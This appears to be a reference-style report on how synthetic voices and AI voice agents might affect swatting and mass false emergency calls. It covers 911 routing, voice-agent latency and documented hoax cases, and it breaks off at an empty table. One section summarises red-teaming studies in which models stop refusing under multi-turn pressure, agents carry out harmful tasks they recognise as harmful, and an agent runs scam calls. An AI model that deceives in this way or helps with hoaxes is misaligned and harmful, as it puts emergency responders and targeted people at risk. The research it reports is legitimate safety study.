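# Synthetic voices and mass false reports to emergency services

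## How an emergency call is answered and why it is believed

A false emergency report is a call or message that tells the police, a fire brigade or an ambulance service about an emergency that does not exist. Until recently, a person had to voice every such call, either live or in a recording. Software can now produce a synthetic voice, which may or may not imitate a particular person, and other software can write the words and add background sound. A voice agent combines these abilities in a live call. It listens, composes replies with a language model (the kind of AI program behind chatbots) and speaks them. How much trouble this can cause depends on how emergency services handle calls, and especially on how little the call-taker knows about the caller. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the emergency number is 911.

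### From phone to patrol car

The American 911 system was built around landlines, and a landline call is still the easiest to follow. When someone dials 911, the phone company passes the call to a selective router, a switch that handles only emergency calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, describes the rest of the route in *Facilitating Implementation of Next Generation 911 Services (NG911)* (2026). One database lists every valid street address in the area, and another pairs phone numbers with those addresses. The router uses both to match the caller's location to the emergency call centre for that area. (US documents call it a PSAP, for public safety answering point, or an ECC, for emergency communications centre.) The call then travels through the local exchange, typically over lines reserved for emergency calls.

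At the centre, a call taker answers and decides what type of emergency it is. The centre's equipment looks up the number and address in the same databases and shows both on a screen while the call taker asks what has happened. The call taker enters the answers into a dispatch system, and a dispatcher sends a crew. This can be very quick. *Celebrating the Professionals Who Answer the Call* (Roth, 2026) describes an analyst in Dallas who checked the location, typed in the details and handed the case to dispatch within seconds, while keeping track of another serious incident.

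A landline's address is good evidence of where the caller is because the line is physically connected to a building, but few callers now use landlines. In North Carolina in November 2025, 3 per cent of 911 calls came from landlines and 87 per cent from mobile phones, according to the North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *Year-Over-Year Comparisons*. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Generation 911 Technologies* explains that phone companies had to adapt a system built on home addresses to work with mobile phones.

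For a mobile call, the carrier must supply the caller's number and the position of the cell tower that picked up the call, and then the longitude and latitude of the phone itself. Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *911 Service*, national carriers must deliver either a street address, with the flat or suite number where needed, or coordinates within 50 metres, for 80 per cent of wireless calls. A circle of that radius can include several houses. The rules on outdoor accuracy also allow up to 30 seconds for the position to arrive, so a call taker may start the conversation knowing only the tower's position. The call may also go to the wrong centre, because carriers have traditionally routed mobile calls by tower, and a tower may be across a county line from the caller. The FCC's *Location-Based Routing for Wireless 911 Calls* (2024) introduced rules for routing by the phone's own location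 instead.

VoIP, telephone service carried over the internet, makes a phone number an even less reliable guide to the caller's location. A subscriber can use a number with a Kansas area code from a laptop in another country. The address that a centre sees is often the one the subscriber registered with the provider, which may be out of date if the subscriber has moved. The FCC's *Modernizing the 911 Framework* (2026) notes that many internet calling apps cannot reach 911, or can do so only in a limited way.

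A caller can also avoid the 911 network by dialling the non-emergency line of a police department or call centre, which is an ordinary phone number that anyone in the world can call. Such a call does not pass through the selective router and carries no 911 location record. The call taker sees at most the caller ID, which a caller can change to show a number he or she has no right to use (caller ID spoofing). An August 2026 FBI warning lists a call to one of these lines as a possible sign of a hoaxer whose VoIP service cannot dial 911 directly. The call may still reach the same person who answers 911. In a 2025 survey by the software company Carbyne and the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), 79 per cent of centres had the same staff answer both kinds of line, according to EMS1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout*.

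### What Next Generation 911 changes

States are replacing the old network with Next Generation 911 (NG911), which carries emergency calls over internet technology. Each carrier keeps its customers' locations on its own server instead of in the old address database. A validation service checks the address against a digital map, a routing service finds the response zone that contains it, and a firewall separates the emergency network from everything outside it. Centres will be able to receive text, photographs, video and sensor data, and to pass calls to one another when one fails. These changes should give the call taker a better idea of where a call comes from, but they don't test whether the report is true.

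The change is far from finished. By the FCC's count, local authorities sent carriers more than 190 requests to begin the first of its two phases between March 2025 and June 2026. Those requests covered more than 2,200 centres in all or part of 28 states. They had sent one request for the second phase. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2026) estimates that the remaining work will cost between $5.8 billion and $9.27 billion. In the meantime, many places handle calls with a mixture of old and new equipment, including selective routers and old databases. The new design also carries calls from wide regions over shared long-distance links, and the FCC traces several recent outages, some of them statewide, to failures in those links.

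### The duty to connect every call

A carrier connects an ordinary phone call only if it recognises the customer. US regulations exempt emergency calls from this check, requiring carriers to transmit all wireless 911 calls "without respect to their call validation process" (eCFR).

The FCC's *911 Call-Forwarding Requirements for Non-Service-Initialized Phones* (2015) recounts how mobile networks came to be required to pass on every 911 call. In the mid-1990s, a network that did not recognise a caller might ask for information such as credit card details before connecting the call. The FCC concluded in 1996 that in an emergency this delay could amount to a refusal of help. It first required carriers to pass on calls from any handset that transmitted an identification code, and let each call centre decide whether to accept calls from other handsets. A year later it found that networks could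 not distinguish the two types of handset without the checks it wanted to abolish, so it extended the requirement to all calls.

Mobile phones with no active subscription, which regulators call non-service-initialized, can still reach 911. The centre that answers gets no subscriber name, address or callback number. The screen may show zeros or the handset's own identifier instead of a number (Guri, Mirsky and Elovici, 2016, *9-1-1 DDoS*). If the line drops, the call taker cannot call back to ask whether the caller still needs help.

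The FCC knew in 1996 that requiring carriers to connect emergency calls from phones without service would make hoaxes easier, and complaints followed. Tennessee counted 188 valid emergencies among more than 10,000 calls from such phones over three months in 2008. North Carolina's centres took 159,129 of these calls in a single month that year and classed 83.5 per cent as non-emergencies and 7.2 per cent as malicious. NENA, which had defended the duty, withdrew its support in 2013, and in 2015 the FCC proposed ending it after a six-month transition. Yet the duty still appears among carriers' obligations in the FCC's draft notice of September 2026. The North Carolina figures suggest one reason it is hard to drop. Fewer than one in ten calls fell into neither category, but they still numbered nearly 15,000 in a month, and some people have no other phone.

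Other countries set different limits on which phones can make emergency calls. British mobile networks do not connect emergency calls from a phone with no SIM card, and Germany has required an active SIM since 2009, largely because of hoax calls. European Union law guarantees free calls to 112 in every member state but lets national governments decide whether to require a SIM card. In Britain, an operator working for the telephone company BT answers 999 and 112 calls first, asks which service the caller wants and connects the call to that service's control room. In the US, the call normally goes straight to the local centre.

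### Why call takers believe the caller

By design, a 911 centre has to answer callers it cannot identify, and its working rule is to believe them. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, tells call centres in a poster on hoax calls that any incoming call "should be treated as legitimate until proven otherwise". The Massachusetts State 911 Department (2018) applies the same presumption to mobile calls that may have been dialled by accident, until the call taker has completed a set procedure. Dispatchers have a rhyme for the rule, "when in doubt, send them out", which the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026) repeats with approval.

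Call takers believe false reports partly because they have no better information than the call itself. The National 911 Program warned in 2015 guidance that they cannot at first distinguish this type of hoax from a real incident, and that the callers often have a plausible story and personal details. Real callers may whisper, contradict themselves or get the address wrong, so these are not reliable signs of a hoax. Call takers also have no time to investigate before acting. APCO, the professional association for emergency communications staff, observed in 2026 that responding and verifying have to happen at the same time.

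The other reason is that ignoring a real emergency usually does more harm than responding to a false one. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *L* the harm done by sending nobody to a real emergency, and *C* the harm done by sending a crew to a false one. Sending a crew does less harm on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If ignoring a real shooting is a hundred times worse than a wasted trip, it makes sense to send a crew to any report with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being true. A call taker would need very strong evidence of a hoax to put the chance below that. The threshold rises if the crew's arrival is itself dangerous, because *C* is then much larger. That affects how the police should approach the address more than whether they should go.

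The volume of calls also leaves call-takers little time to doubt them. The usual estimate, which Roth repeats, is that US centres answer more than 240 million 911 calls a year. The FCC's *Sixteenth Annual Report to Congress* (2024) gives a lower total of 216.3 million voice calls in 2023, based on state returns that lack totals from Arizona, Montana and Wisconsin. Arizona's partial figures would bring the sum to about 221 million, so 240 million looks a little high, though several other states sent incomplete data. Even the lower count is almost seven calls a second, spread over some 5,100 centres. Centres also take non-emergency calls, which make up roughly half of the approximately 1.2 million calls a year in Fairfax County, Virginia.

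Many centres do this work short-handed. Charalambous (2023), in *'Difference between life and death'*, reported that one in four jobs in US centres were vacant between 2019 and 2022. Vacancies varied widely. In the survey behind *More Than Half of 911 Centers Face Staffing Crisis*, 271 of 774 centres had at least 30 per cent of their posts unfilled in 2022, and 13 of those had 70 per cent or more unfilled. Shortages may have eased since. The share of centres with any open position fell from 82 to 74 per cent between the 2024 and 2025 surveys that EMS1 covered, and the Maryland 9-1-1 Specialist Recruitment and Retention Workgroup (2025) found 14.5 per cent of posts vacant across that state's 24 main centres. These surveys asked different centres different questions, so they do not establish a trend, but they all indicate that few centres have people to spare for checking doubtful calls at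 length.

### Three ways to do harm with a false call

Swatting is the false report of a grave emergency to send armed police to a chosen place. It is named after SWAT teams, the heavily armed police units that callers want sent. By 2008 the FBI was warning the public about swatting as a new practice, then mostly carried out by telephone hackers. It later spread among online gamers. In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles, drawn into a quarrel between two gamers, phoned the city hall in Wichita, Kansas, and claimed to have shot his father and to be holding his family hostage. City staff passed the call to 911. Police surrounded the address he had given, and an officer shot and killed Andrew Finch, who lived there and had no part in the quarrel. The FBI now sees a shift in targets from personal enemies to schools, hospitals, places of worship and government buildings, with callers targeting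 many places at once in coordinated campaigns.

A single swatting call can kill because the police believe it. False reports in large numbers can do damage even if every response is calm and nobody at the scene is hurt, because they occupy crews. A fire engine sent to a school with no fire is unavailable for a real fire elsewhere, and the people there wait longer for help and may never learn why. Officials in Laredo, Texas, told the FCC that they had to send responders to bomb threats from phones without service whenever they could not be certain the call was a hoax.

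Telephony denial of service (TDoS) means filling a phone system with calls so that other callers cannot get through. It works whether or not call takers believe the calls, since even a silent call occupies a line. Spokane County, Washington, reported losing one of its 911 lines to a single phone that somebody had left connected. A convincing story keeps the line busy for longer, because a call taker stays on with a caller who seems to need help. According to EMS1, 9 per cent of the centres in the 2025 survey had suffered a TDoS attack or some other cyberattack in the previous year. The survey did not separate the two, so the share that suffered TDoS could be much smaller.

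## What generative AI makes cheaper in a false emergency call

To make a false emergency call, a person needs a voice nobody will recognise, a story, answers to the call taker's questions, some knowledge of the place, the right language, a phone line, time and a willingness to risk arrest. Some callers also add background noise. Generative AI greatly reduces the money or effort that some of these require but barely changes others, partly because several already required almost none.

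### The voice, the story and the setting

A hoaxer who speaks in their own voice leaves evidence on the recording. In 2022, NPR's *Those fake active shooter calls to schools?* compared recordings of false shooting reports from four states with a bomb hoax from earlier that year, and found much the same voice, accent and story. Synthetic speech hides the caller's own voice, but older speech software did that too. When VICE reported in 2023 on a seller of hoax calls known as Torswats, it could not tell whether the voice came from AI or another speech program. Newer software mainly adds the ability to sound like a frightened person. Using the same synthetic voice repeatedly also creates a pattern, and VICE found the Torswats voice very consistent from call to call.

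*Not My Voice!* (2024), a paper on the harms of speech generators, argues that these programs give swatters anonymity and let them make false calls more often. Prasad (2024), in *Swatting*, writes that AI can produce all the audio of a swatting call in an untraceable voice "for free". The voice may be untraceable, but investigators can trace a call in other ways.

Inventing a story for a false emergency call has never taken much effort. In April 2022 a caller told a sheriff's office in Louisiana that there was "a suspicious backpack" in a classroom, and that was enough to empty the school and start a search. A language model can write such a story in seconds, which saves very little effort on a single call. Across several calls, it can also word each story differently, which would make it harder to spot that they have the same source.

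The Louisiana caller claimed to be a student but, according to NPR, sounded like a grown man with a North African accent. The school was evacuated anyway, so a caller did not need to sound local. AI makes more difference to someone who does not speak the language at all. Prasad notes that extremist groups can use it to write grammatical text in many languages, and voice agents can now hold spoken conversations in languages other than English. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) tested three that negotiated freight prices in Spanish. Countries whose language few outsiders speak may therefore lose some protection against hoaxes from abroad.

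Hoaxers still have to research local details. According to the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026), they collect relatives' names, staff lists, building layouts and the name of the local police force from leaked data, social media and commercial data brokers. A language model could probably sort through this material faster than a person, but it cannot supply facts that nobody has published. Language models also sometimes invent details, which a call taker with a map may be able to catch.

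The Public Safety Threat Alliance considers recorded gunfire and screaming far more dangerous than synthetic voices, because they can overwhelm a call taker's doubts. Such recordings don't require AI. In August 2025, the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism (GPAHE) listened to a member of the group Purgatory make false reports in front of an online audience, speaking live and sometimes adding a shotgun blast. Police in Michigan still recognised his calls to them as false.

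### How a voice agent answers questions

A recording cannot reply to a call taker, so a question or two will usually expose it. With typed text-to-speech, a person listens to the question, types an answer and has software read it aloud. This hides the caller's voice, but it is slow and still takes up one person per call. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs more than 20 seconds to type a fifteen-word answer. VICE reported that the Torswats voice answered questions such as "where are you located" in close to real time, but could not establish how.

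A voice agent can hold a conversation without anyone having to listen or type. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) describes two main designs. In a cascade, speech recognition turns the other person's words into text, a language model writes a reply and speech synthesis reads it out. In a speech-to-speech system, a single model takes in and produces sound. A cascade is often easier to control because its builder can replace each part separately. A speech-to-speech model can respond faster and pick up on tone of voice, which a transcript may lose.

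Both designs leave a gap before each answer. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), a paper on voice agents in health care, treats the gap as a sum:

delay = detecting the end of speech + finishing the transcript + first words from the language model + first sound from the synthesiser + playback delay

Some of these stages overlap. In the two cascades that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, the transcript was almost always ready before the agent detected that the other person had finished speaking. The researchers played the same 47 recorded lines to all three of their agents and timed the replies at the listener's end. Median waits ranged from 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, or from 1.8 to 2.1 seconds when the agent did not use other software, such as the program that checked its price offers. A hoax call would probably need no such checks, but the test left out the telephone network,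 which would add some delay. In human conversation, the next speaker most often starts within a fifth of a second.

Meyer and colleagues tested eleven voice agents in 3,300 simulated calls to the card service of a fictional bank. Nine had a median delay of 1.2 to 2.4 seconds, and the other two took about 6 and 16 seconds. A two-second pause before every answer is noticeable, but a call taker could not treat it as proof of a hoax because frightened people hesitate too.

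Interruptions may give an agent away more easily. With their default settings, both cascades in the Spanish test stopped talking at almost every "uh-huh" from the other speaker. In five of 30 calls, they also took an "ok" spoken over them as agreement to a deal. The speech-to-speech model did not make that mistake in any of its 15 calls, so call takers may not be able to rely on this weakness for long.

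Meyer and colleagues estimated that the ten agents they could price cost between 1.6 and 20.8 cents a call, for calls that typically lasted one to two minutes. These estimates exclude phone charges and, for some agents, the cost of running a server. A person paid $10 an hour costs about 24 cents for an 85-second call, so software saves very little money on each call. But software, unlike a person, can hold many conversations at once.

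### Whether models refuse to deceive

A hoaxer who uses someone else's AI model has to get it to help with the lie, and models usually refuse blunt requests. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of models that understand speech, in English and Chinese. Most refused more than 91 per cent of openly harmful requests, and the lowest rate was 82.5 per cent. They refused spoken requests about as often as written ones. But when the researchers kept pressing over several turns, most models refused fewer than 15 per cent of written requests. The refusal rate for spoken requests fell less.

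AI agents seem to refuse harmful tasks less often than these figures for blunt requests would suggest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, gave agents harmful tasks on real phones with 27 commercial apps. The agents operated the apps but did not make voice calls. They seldom refused and completed 68.8 per cent of the tasks on average. In some cases, an agent recognised that a request was harmful and carried it out anyway.

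The scams in *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) are closer to a hoax call because the lie has to stay consistent over a whole conversation. Badhe built an agent that pursued a scam in stages, kept track of what the victim had said and changed its approach when the victim resisted. The five scams included a false check on medical insurance and a false demand from the police or the tax office. The victims were simple scripted programs, some compliant, some sceptical and some cautious.

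Badhe tested GPT-4, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 70B in 270 runs, either asking for the scam outright or letting the agent work towards it over several turns. The models refused 84 to 100 per cent of the outright requests, but only 17 to 32 per cent of the multi-turn ones. Badhe then ran 300 complete conversations, each with four goals, such as gaining the victim's trust and obtaining private information. The agent reached all four in 43 to 74 per cent of conversations, depending on the model and the scam. Posing as an authority had the lowest success rate with every model.

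Five people also rated transcripts of 50 of the agent's conversations and 50 real scam calls on a scale of one to five. The agent scored 3.4 for plausibility and 3.6 for persuasiveness, while the real scammers scored 3.6 and 3.9.

These results are weaker evidence about live calls than the paper's subtitle, *How AI Agents Can Simulate Human-Level Scam Calls*, suggests. Every test used text only, so the agent did not face delays, mishearing or interruptions, and it was talking to a scripted program, which is much easier to handle than a person. The models tested are also well behind those available now. The completion rates are inconsistent with the reported method, because Badhe reports 20 conversations for each pairing of model and scam, which can only produce multiples of 5 per cent, yet the published rates include 43, 59 and 61. The finding about refusals does not depend on those rates,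 and Wang and colleagues saw a similar drop over several turns in newer models.

An earlier experiment did use live calls to people. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (vishing is fraud by phone call), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) recruited 240 volunteers to play a secretary at an invented company. Each volunteer took three calls from a voice agent, which tried in one of them to get a password or other private information. Overall, 52 per cent of volunteers disclosed it, including 77 per cent of those who had received no warning and 33 per cent of those who had received the strongest one. The information was fictitious, so the volunteers had less reason to protect it than a real secretary would.

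The system cost between $0.50 and $1.16 for each successful deception. The average across all calls, including failed ones, was about 39 cents. That is somewhat more than in the 2026 tests, although the two estimates may not cover the same expenses.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that neither *ScamAgents* nor the 2024 experiment investigated how people judge whether such a voice is authentic. Figueiredo and colleagues did ask their volunteers how realistic the calls had been, but only after revealing that the caller was a machine, and 68 per cent found them realistic.

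None of these tests involved an emergency call centre, and a call taker could be easier or harder to fool than a scam victim. Reporting an emergency to someone whose working rule is to believe it should be easier than talking someone into giving away money or secrets. But call takers answer emergency calls all day and lead the conversation themselves, so they are more likely than a volunteer playing a secretary to notice an answer that does not fit. Nobody has published a measurement of which effect is larger.

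### What one caller did without AI

The best reason to doubt that AI changes much is that the user of one internet phone account reached 125 places over 40 days in March and April 2022. Nearly all were schools, police, fire departments or emergency dispatchers, according to a call log NPR obtained for the number behind the Louisiana bomb hoax. Sometimes a new call began only four seconds after the last one ended. On 21 April alone, the user called 80 places in Louisiana, Arizona and New Mexico.

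A wave of false reports of school shootings followed that autumn. NPR found local news reports of false threats to 182 schools in 28 states between 13 September and 21 October. The callers used at least eight phone numbers in one five-day stretch. They needed only a list of targets, a short story and a few free days. The calls came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and none is known to have involved AI.

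The caller was slower on average than the four-second gaps suggest. About 350 of the 437 calls in the log were outgoing, and he made more than three-quarters of those on three days. On those days he averaged nearly 90 calls over six to eight hours, or about one every five minutes. At that pace, a hoaxer can disrupt dozens of schools in a day without AI.

Voice agents could make the same 90 calls at once. This would matter most where the harm depends on timing. A campaign that lasts all day gives the first places called time to warn the others, but simultaneous calls would not. Voice agents could also occupy many call takers at once, while one person can occupy only one.

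### What sellers charge

If AI had made hoax calls much cheaper to produce, sellers might charge less for them. VICE reported advertised prices for 2023. Purgatory's 2025 prices come from FOX 29's *Online group responsible for hoax active shooter calls at US universities* and The Independent's *Inside the group that has been sparking panic on college campuses* (2025), which both drew on Wired's reporting. The Public Safety Threat Alliance gives an average price for 2026.

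| Date | Seller | Hoax on offer | Asking price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Torswats | Police search a home and handcuff the victim | $50 | VICE |
| 2023 | Torswats | School closure | $75 | VICE |
| August 2025 | Purgatory | False threat to a school | $20, then $95 | FOX 29 |
| August 2025 | Purgatory | False threat to a hospital, business or airport | $50 | The Independent |
| 2026 | Sellers in general | School closure or armed police at a home | $50 to $75 on average | Public Safety Threat Alliance |

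These prices do not fall steadily. Purgatory raised its price from $20 to $95 once it became famous. The prices also do not depend clearly on whether the caller used a synthetic voice. Torswats used one in 2023 and charged more than Purgatory first did in 2025, when the Purgatory member whom GPAHE overheard was speaking live. The 2026 average may not be new information, since it matches the two Torswats prices exactly and the Public Safety Threat Alliance cites no source for it.

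These are asking prices, and nobody outside the groups knows how many customers paid them. Purgatory's self-described co-leader told Wired that the group had earned about $100,000 in the roughly one week since 21 August 2025. Even at $95 each, that would take more than a thousand school hoaxes, so the claim was probably a boast.

Asking prices also depend on much besides the cost of making a call. GPAHE describes Purgatory as part of a network whose members gain status by proving they committed crimes, and people who want status may work for very little. AlterNet's *'Traumatic' wave of active-shooter hoaxes on campuses linked to right-wing extremist group* reports that Purgatory also offered to put a brick through a window for $15, only $5 less than a school hoax, even though someone would have to do it in person. If a minute or two of a caller's time was never worth more than a few cents,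 replacing the caller with software would barely change the price. The prices therefore don't show whether AI has made hoaxes cheaper.

### The phone line and the risk of arrest

Phone lines, which AI does not supply, were already easy to get. In 2022 an NPR reporter needed only an email address and less than a minute to get a working number from an internet calling service. Keeping a number is harder, because the provider can close the account. The company behind the Louisiana number eventually banned all use of its service from Ethiopia, where the account's internet addresses were registered. A hoaxer also needs many numbers to hold many conversations at once. The voice agents of Figueiredo and colleagues could call several people in parallel, but each agent needed its own number. How well providers check their customers therefore matters more when software conducts the calls.

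The risk of arrest changes less than talk of untraceable voices implies. Investigators in Louisiana did not need the caller's voice to trace the phone number to an account, an email address and a set of internet addresses. The trail led to Ethiopia, where they could not pursue it. An expert told NPR that criminals sell access to hacked Ethiopian connections, so the caller may have been somewhere else. A synthetic voice would have made no difference to the investigation. Buyers leave traces as well. According to VICE, authorities charged a 16-year-old boy with ordering one of the Torswats hoaxes, although he did not make the call.

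Some hoaxers hardly seem to care about arrest. The Purgatory caller told his audience that he was already under house arrest. Even before AI, fear of arrest was a weak limit on people like him and on callers beyond the reach of the local police, and it remains one. AI does remove the need for one human per conversation, so the number of call takers one hoaxer can keep busy at once now depends mainly on how many phone lines the hoaxer can get and how long the providers leave them open.

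## Documented hoax calls and how many used synthetic voices

Since at least 2022, police and reporters have described some hoax calls as "computer-generated", "automated" or "AI", but they have not always meant the same thing. Text-to-speech software existed long before generative AI. Voice changers, which alter a live speaker's voice, were in use by American swatters by 2018. A caller can also play a recording. A listener on the phone may be unable to tell these methods apart, so it matters who decided that a voice was synthetic and how they knew.

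Investigators can confirm that a call used a synthetic voice if they have the caller's software, accounts or admission. If the only evidence is that people who heard the call thought it sounded artificial, a synthetic voice is probable at best. Some claims come with no stated evidence.

### Torswats

The best-documented case is Torswats, the seller of hoax calls who was advertising in 2023. In February of that year, a panicked-sounding man told police that he had placed explosives in Hempstead High School in Dubuque, Iowa. The school locked down, and police searched it and found nothing. VICE later found at least 35 recordings of hoax calls on the Torswats channel on the messaging app Telegram. All but two appeared to use a synthetic voice, usually male but female in several calls. The file names included numbers as high as 170, so there may have been many more calls.

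VICE's reporters judged most of these voices by ear. A police spokesman, Brendan Welsh, also told them that the Dubuque 911 calls used "an automated or synthesized voice", but VICE did not report how the police knew. VICE matched several other recordings to hoaxes in the local news, which had not mentioned a computer-generated voice, so other hoaxes may also have used synthetic voices without anyone reporting it.

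Federal prosecutors later identified Torswats as Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California. Their October 2024 charges, the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alan W. Filion* (2024), list "Torswats" among his aliases. Prosecutors accused him of making more than 375 swatting, hoax and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024. He was 16 when he made most of them, according to the Department of Justice's *California Teenager Pleads Guilty in Florida to Making Hundreds of ‘Swatting’ Calls*.

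Filion pleaded guilty in November 2024 to four counts of making interstate threats, one each for threats to a high school in Washington State, a historically Black college or university in Florida, a religious institution in Florida and a police department in Texas. The Department of Justice announced his 48-month prison sentence in February 2025 in *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*. The judge also imposed three years of supervised release.

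Neither announcement mentions a synthetic voice. According to court records covered in The Spokesman-Review's *California teen who made threats against hundreds of schools, including Central Valley*, Filion used text-to-speech programs to mask his voice. Together with the recordings and the police statement, this is enough to treat the synthetic voice as confirmed. It does not establish that he used generative AI, because the newspaper did not name the programs and older ones could have produced the voice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* lists Torswats among harms from AI but notes that nobody has identified the exact tool.

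Nobody has published a count of how many of the 375 calls used a synthetic voice. The 33 apparently synthetic recordings are fewer than one in ten of the calls, and Filion chose which recordings to upload. In April 2023 he posted a call that he said was in his own voice, one of the first "in a long time". He later had help from other people, including a man with a foreign accent. His use of a synthetic voice in most of the published calls is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

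Using a synthetic voice does not seem to have let Filion make unusually many calls. He averaged about 22 a month over roughly 17 months. The internet phone user whose log NPR obtained made nearly as many outgoing calls in 40 days in 2022 as Filion made in that whole period, with no known use of AI. Software may have hidden Filion's voice, but he still had to handle the calls one at a time, and he was apparently changing the words during the calls to answer questions.

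Although he hid his voice, the FBI found him, and agents searched his home in July 2023 with warrants based on his online posts. He denied knowing why they had come and continued to make threats until his arrest in January 2024.

Filion's calls did harm whatever voice he used. In some cases officers entered homes with their weapons drawn and detained the people inside. In July 2023 he phoned a police department in Texas, posing as a senior federal law enforcement officer, and claimed to have killed the officer's mother. Police and firefighters watched the officer's house before anyone went in, and a neighbour told them who lived there. The officer then invited a senior policeman inside to confirm that nobody was dead.

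### Other calls described as computer-generated

The evidence for other synthetic voices in 2022 and 2023 is weaker. In August 2022 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a member of Congress, said she had been the target of a swatting call. According to a police report that the Daily Dot obtained and VICE cited, a caller with a "computer generated voice" claimed responsibility. That call probably used a synthetic voice, but the quoted description does not establish whether the original hoax call did.

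In March 2023 hoax calls closed several schools in Pennsylvania. VICE reported that the authorities believed the calls were computer-generated, and could not establish whether Torswats had made them. Pitt to the Point's *Swatting calls, fake photos, and Internet hoaxes* called them "AI-generated", which is a stronger claim. The University of Washington police also described some threat calls to schools and colleges as computer-generated, then immediately warned about scammers who clone voices with AI. The police did not say that the hoaxers had used the same technology, though a reader could easily conclude that they had.

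A much larger campaign seems to have depended on a person speaking live. The Washington Post found that hoaxers had targeted more than 500 American schools over about a year, in an investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal. On one morning, they targeted at least nine schools in Michigan. The Post's reporters examined police reports, call recordings, body-camera footage or call logs from incidents in 24 states. They found a pattern involving a man with a heavy accent who may have used a device or app to alter his voice as he spoke, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of US Schools Hit By Potentially Organized Swatting Hoaxes, Report Says*. Some voice changers use AI, but the reports do not establish whether he used a voice changer or, if he did, which one.

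That does not fit well with the idea that AI was behind the growth in swatting. James Turgal, a former FBI official turned executive at the security company Optiv, told Fox News that advances in AI had helped drive the increase by making callers harder for police to trace, which emboldened them. This may be true of some callers, but Filion revealed his identity through his own posts, and the Post's hoaxer reached hundreds of schools with what was probably a human voice. Showing that AI caused the increase would require knowing how many calls used it before and after.

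Evidence from outside the United States is thin. VICE reports that US authorities charged Ashton Connor Garcia, 20, over more than 20 swatting calls in the United States and Canada. Prosecutors believed he used internet telephone technology, but that does not establish whether the voice was synthetic. Prasad (2024), writing for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that Britain's 999 system has also been receiving internet-based calls. Hoaxers could therefore use synthetic voices there too, but this is not evidence that they have.

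### Purgatory and the university hoaxes

In August 2025, as students were returning to American universities, Purgatory began falsely reporting gunmen on campuses. Analysts concluded with high confidence that it had very likely targeted at least ten universities between 21 and 25 August, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*. The Center is a nonprofit that shares threat information with state and local governments. The press reported two more hoaxes on 25 August that fitted the same pattern.

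The callers often claimed that there was a gunman in the library. At about 12.30 p.m. on 21 August, the emergency call centre in Hamilton County, Tennessee, took such a call about the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga. Its staff noted two gunshots during the call. Four hours later, another caller reported a gunman at Villanova University in Pennsylvania, where new students and their families were gathering for an outdoor Mass. Several more calls followed with similar sounds in the background. Villanova sent an alert within about five minutes of the first call and gave the all-clear at 6 p.m.

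The Center for Internet Security describes the script, the gunshot sounds and the internet phone service used in the calls, but does not mention AI. Its analysts observed several of the calls first-hand and warned the police. They would probably have reported it if the voices had been noticeably synthetic. The gunshots could have been recordings.

GPAHE researchers heard the caller speaking live on the night of the Villanova hoax. Using the name Gores, he told a woman at Bucknell University's security office that he was in the library and had seen a man who seemed to be holding a rifle. His online audience laughed while she promised to send police. GPAHE immediately contacted Bucknell to say the report was false.

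This is good evidence that a person was speaking on the calls GPAHE heard, but GPAHE did not hear the Villanova call. Gores claimed to have made that call too, but hoaxers have reasons to exaggerate. Jack Stollsteimer, the local district attorney, told PhillyVoice that he could neither confirm nor deny GPAHE's account. Still, the similar scripts and gunshot sounds make it likely that the group used much the same method throughout.

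The Center for Internet Security's dates put two of Purgatory's ten university hoaxes on 21 August, two on 24 August and six on 25 August. A few people, or even one, could have made that many calls. The dates are inconsistent with a literal reading of the Public Safety Threat Alliance's statement that Purgatory hit the ten universities "simultaneously" using Google Voice numbers. Simultaneous calls would suggest a team of callers or some form of automation.

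Prosecutors in Pennsylvania charged a self-identified member of Purgatory in April 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”*, the defendant is a juvenile who chose universities and other institutions at random and had no connection with them. The announcement does not mention AI. The charges are only accusations, and federal law keeps the records of juvenile cases confidential, so the public may never learn what software was behind a call, even if investigators have found it. The group has been inactive since late 2025, but some of its members have joined similar groups.

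### The hoaxes of 2026

Hoaxers continued to target campuses in 2026 and began targeting zoos. According to the Public Safety Threat Alliance, coordinated threats led several universities to evacuate early in the year. Hoaxes aimed at zoos and government buildings caused evacuations and lockdowns. The coordination that the FBI sees in recent hoaxes is not evidence of AI, since the campaigns of 2022 and 2025 were also coordinated but used human callers.

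Some of the cases resemble older ones. In February 2026, a caller using an internet phone service told police that he had just shot his wife. The address belonged to an employee of an online gaming company who had been swatted before, and police in another state had received a similar call from the same number. In April, a man told an elementary school that he had put bombs in the bins, the bushes and the ceiling. Filion had made a similar claim to the high school in Washington State in October 2022, saying he had hidden pipe bombs in the bins, bathrooms and ceiling tiles.

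The Alliance attributes an AI-generated voice to only one of the 2026 calls it describes. In that call, made in March, the caller demanded $10,000 from a police dispatch centre and threatened to set off a bomb if nobody paid. The caller refused to give personal information, and the centre could not trace the number. The Alliance cites a suspicious activity report from the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a government office that collects reports of threats from police. It does not explain how anyone identified the voice as AI-generated. If staff only thought it sounded artificial, an older speech program might have produced it.

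The table compares the evidence about these voices.

| Hoax | Basis for the judgement | Synthetic voice | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
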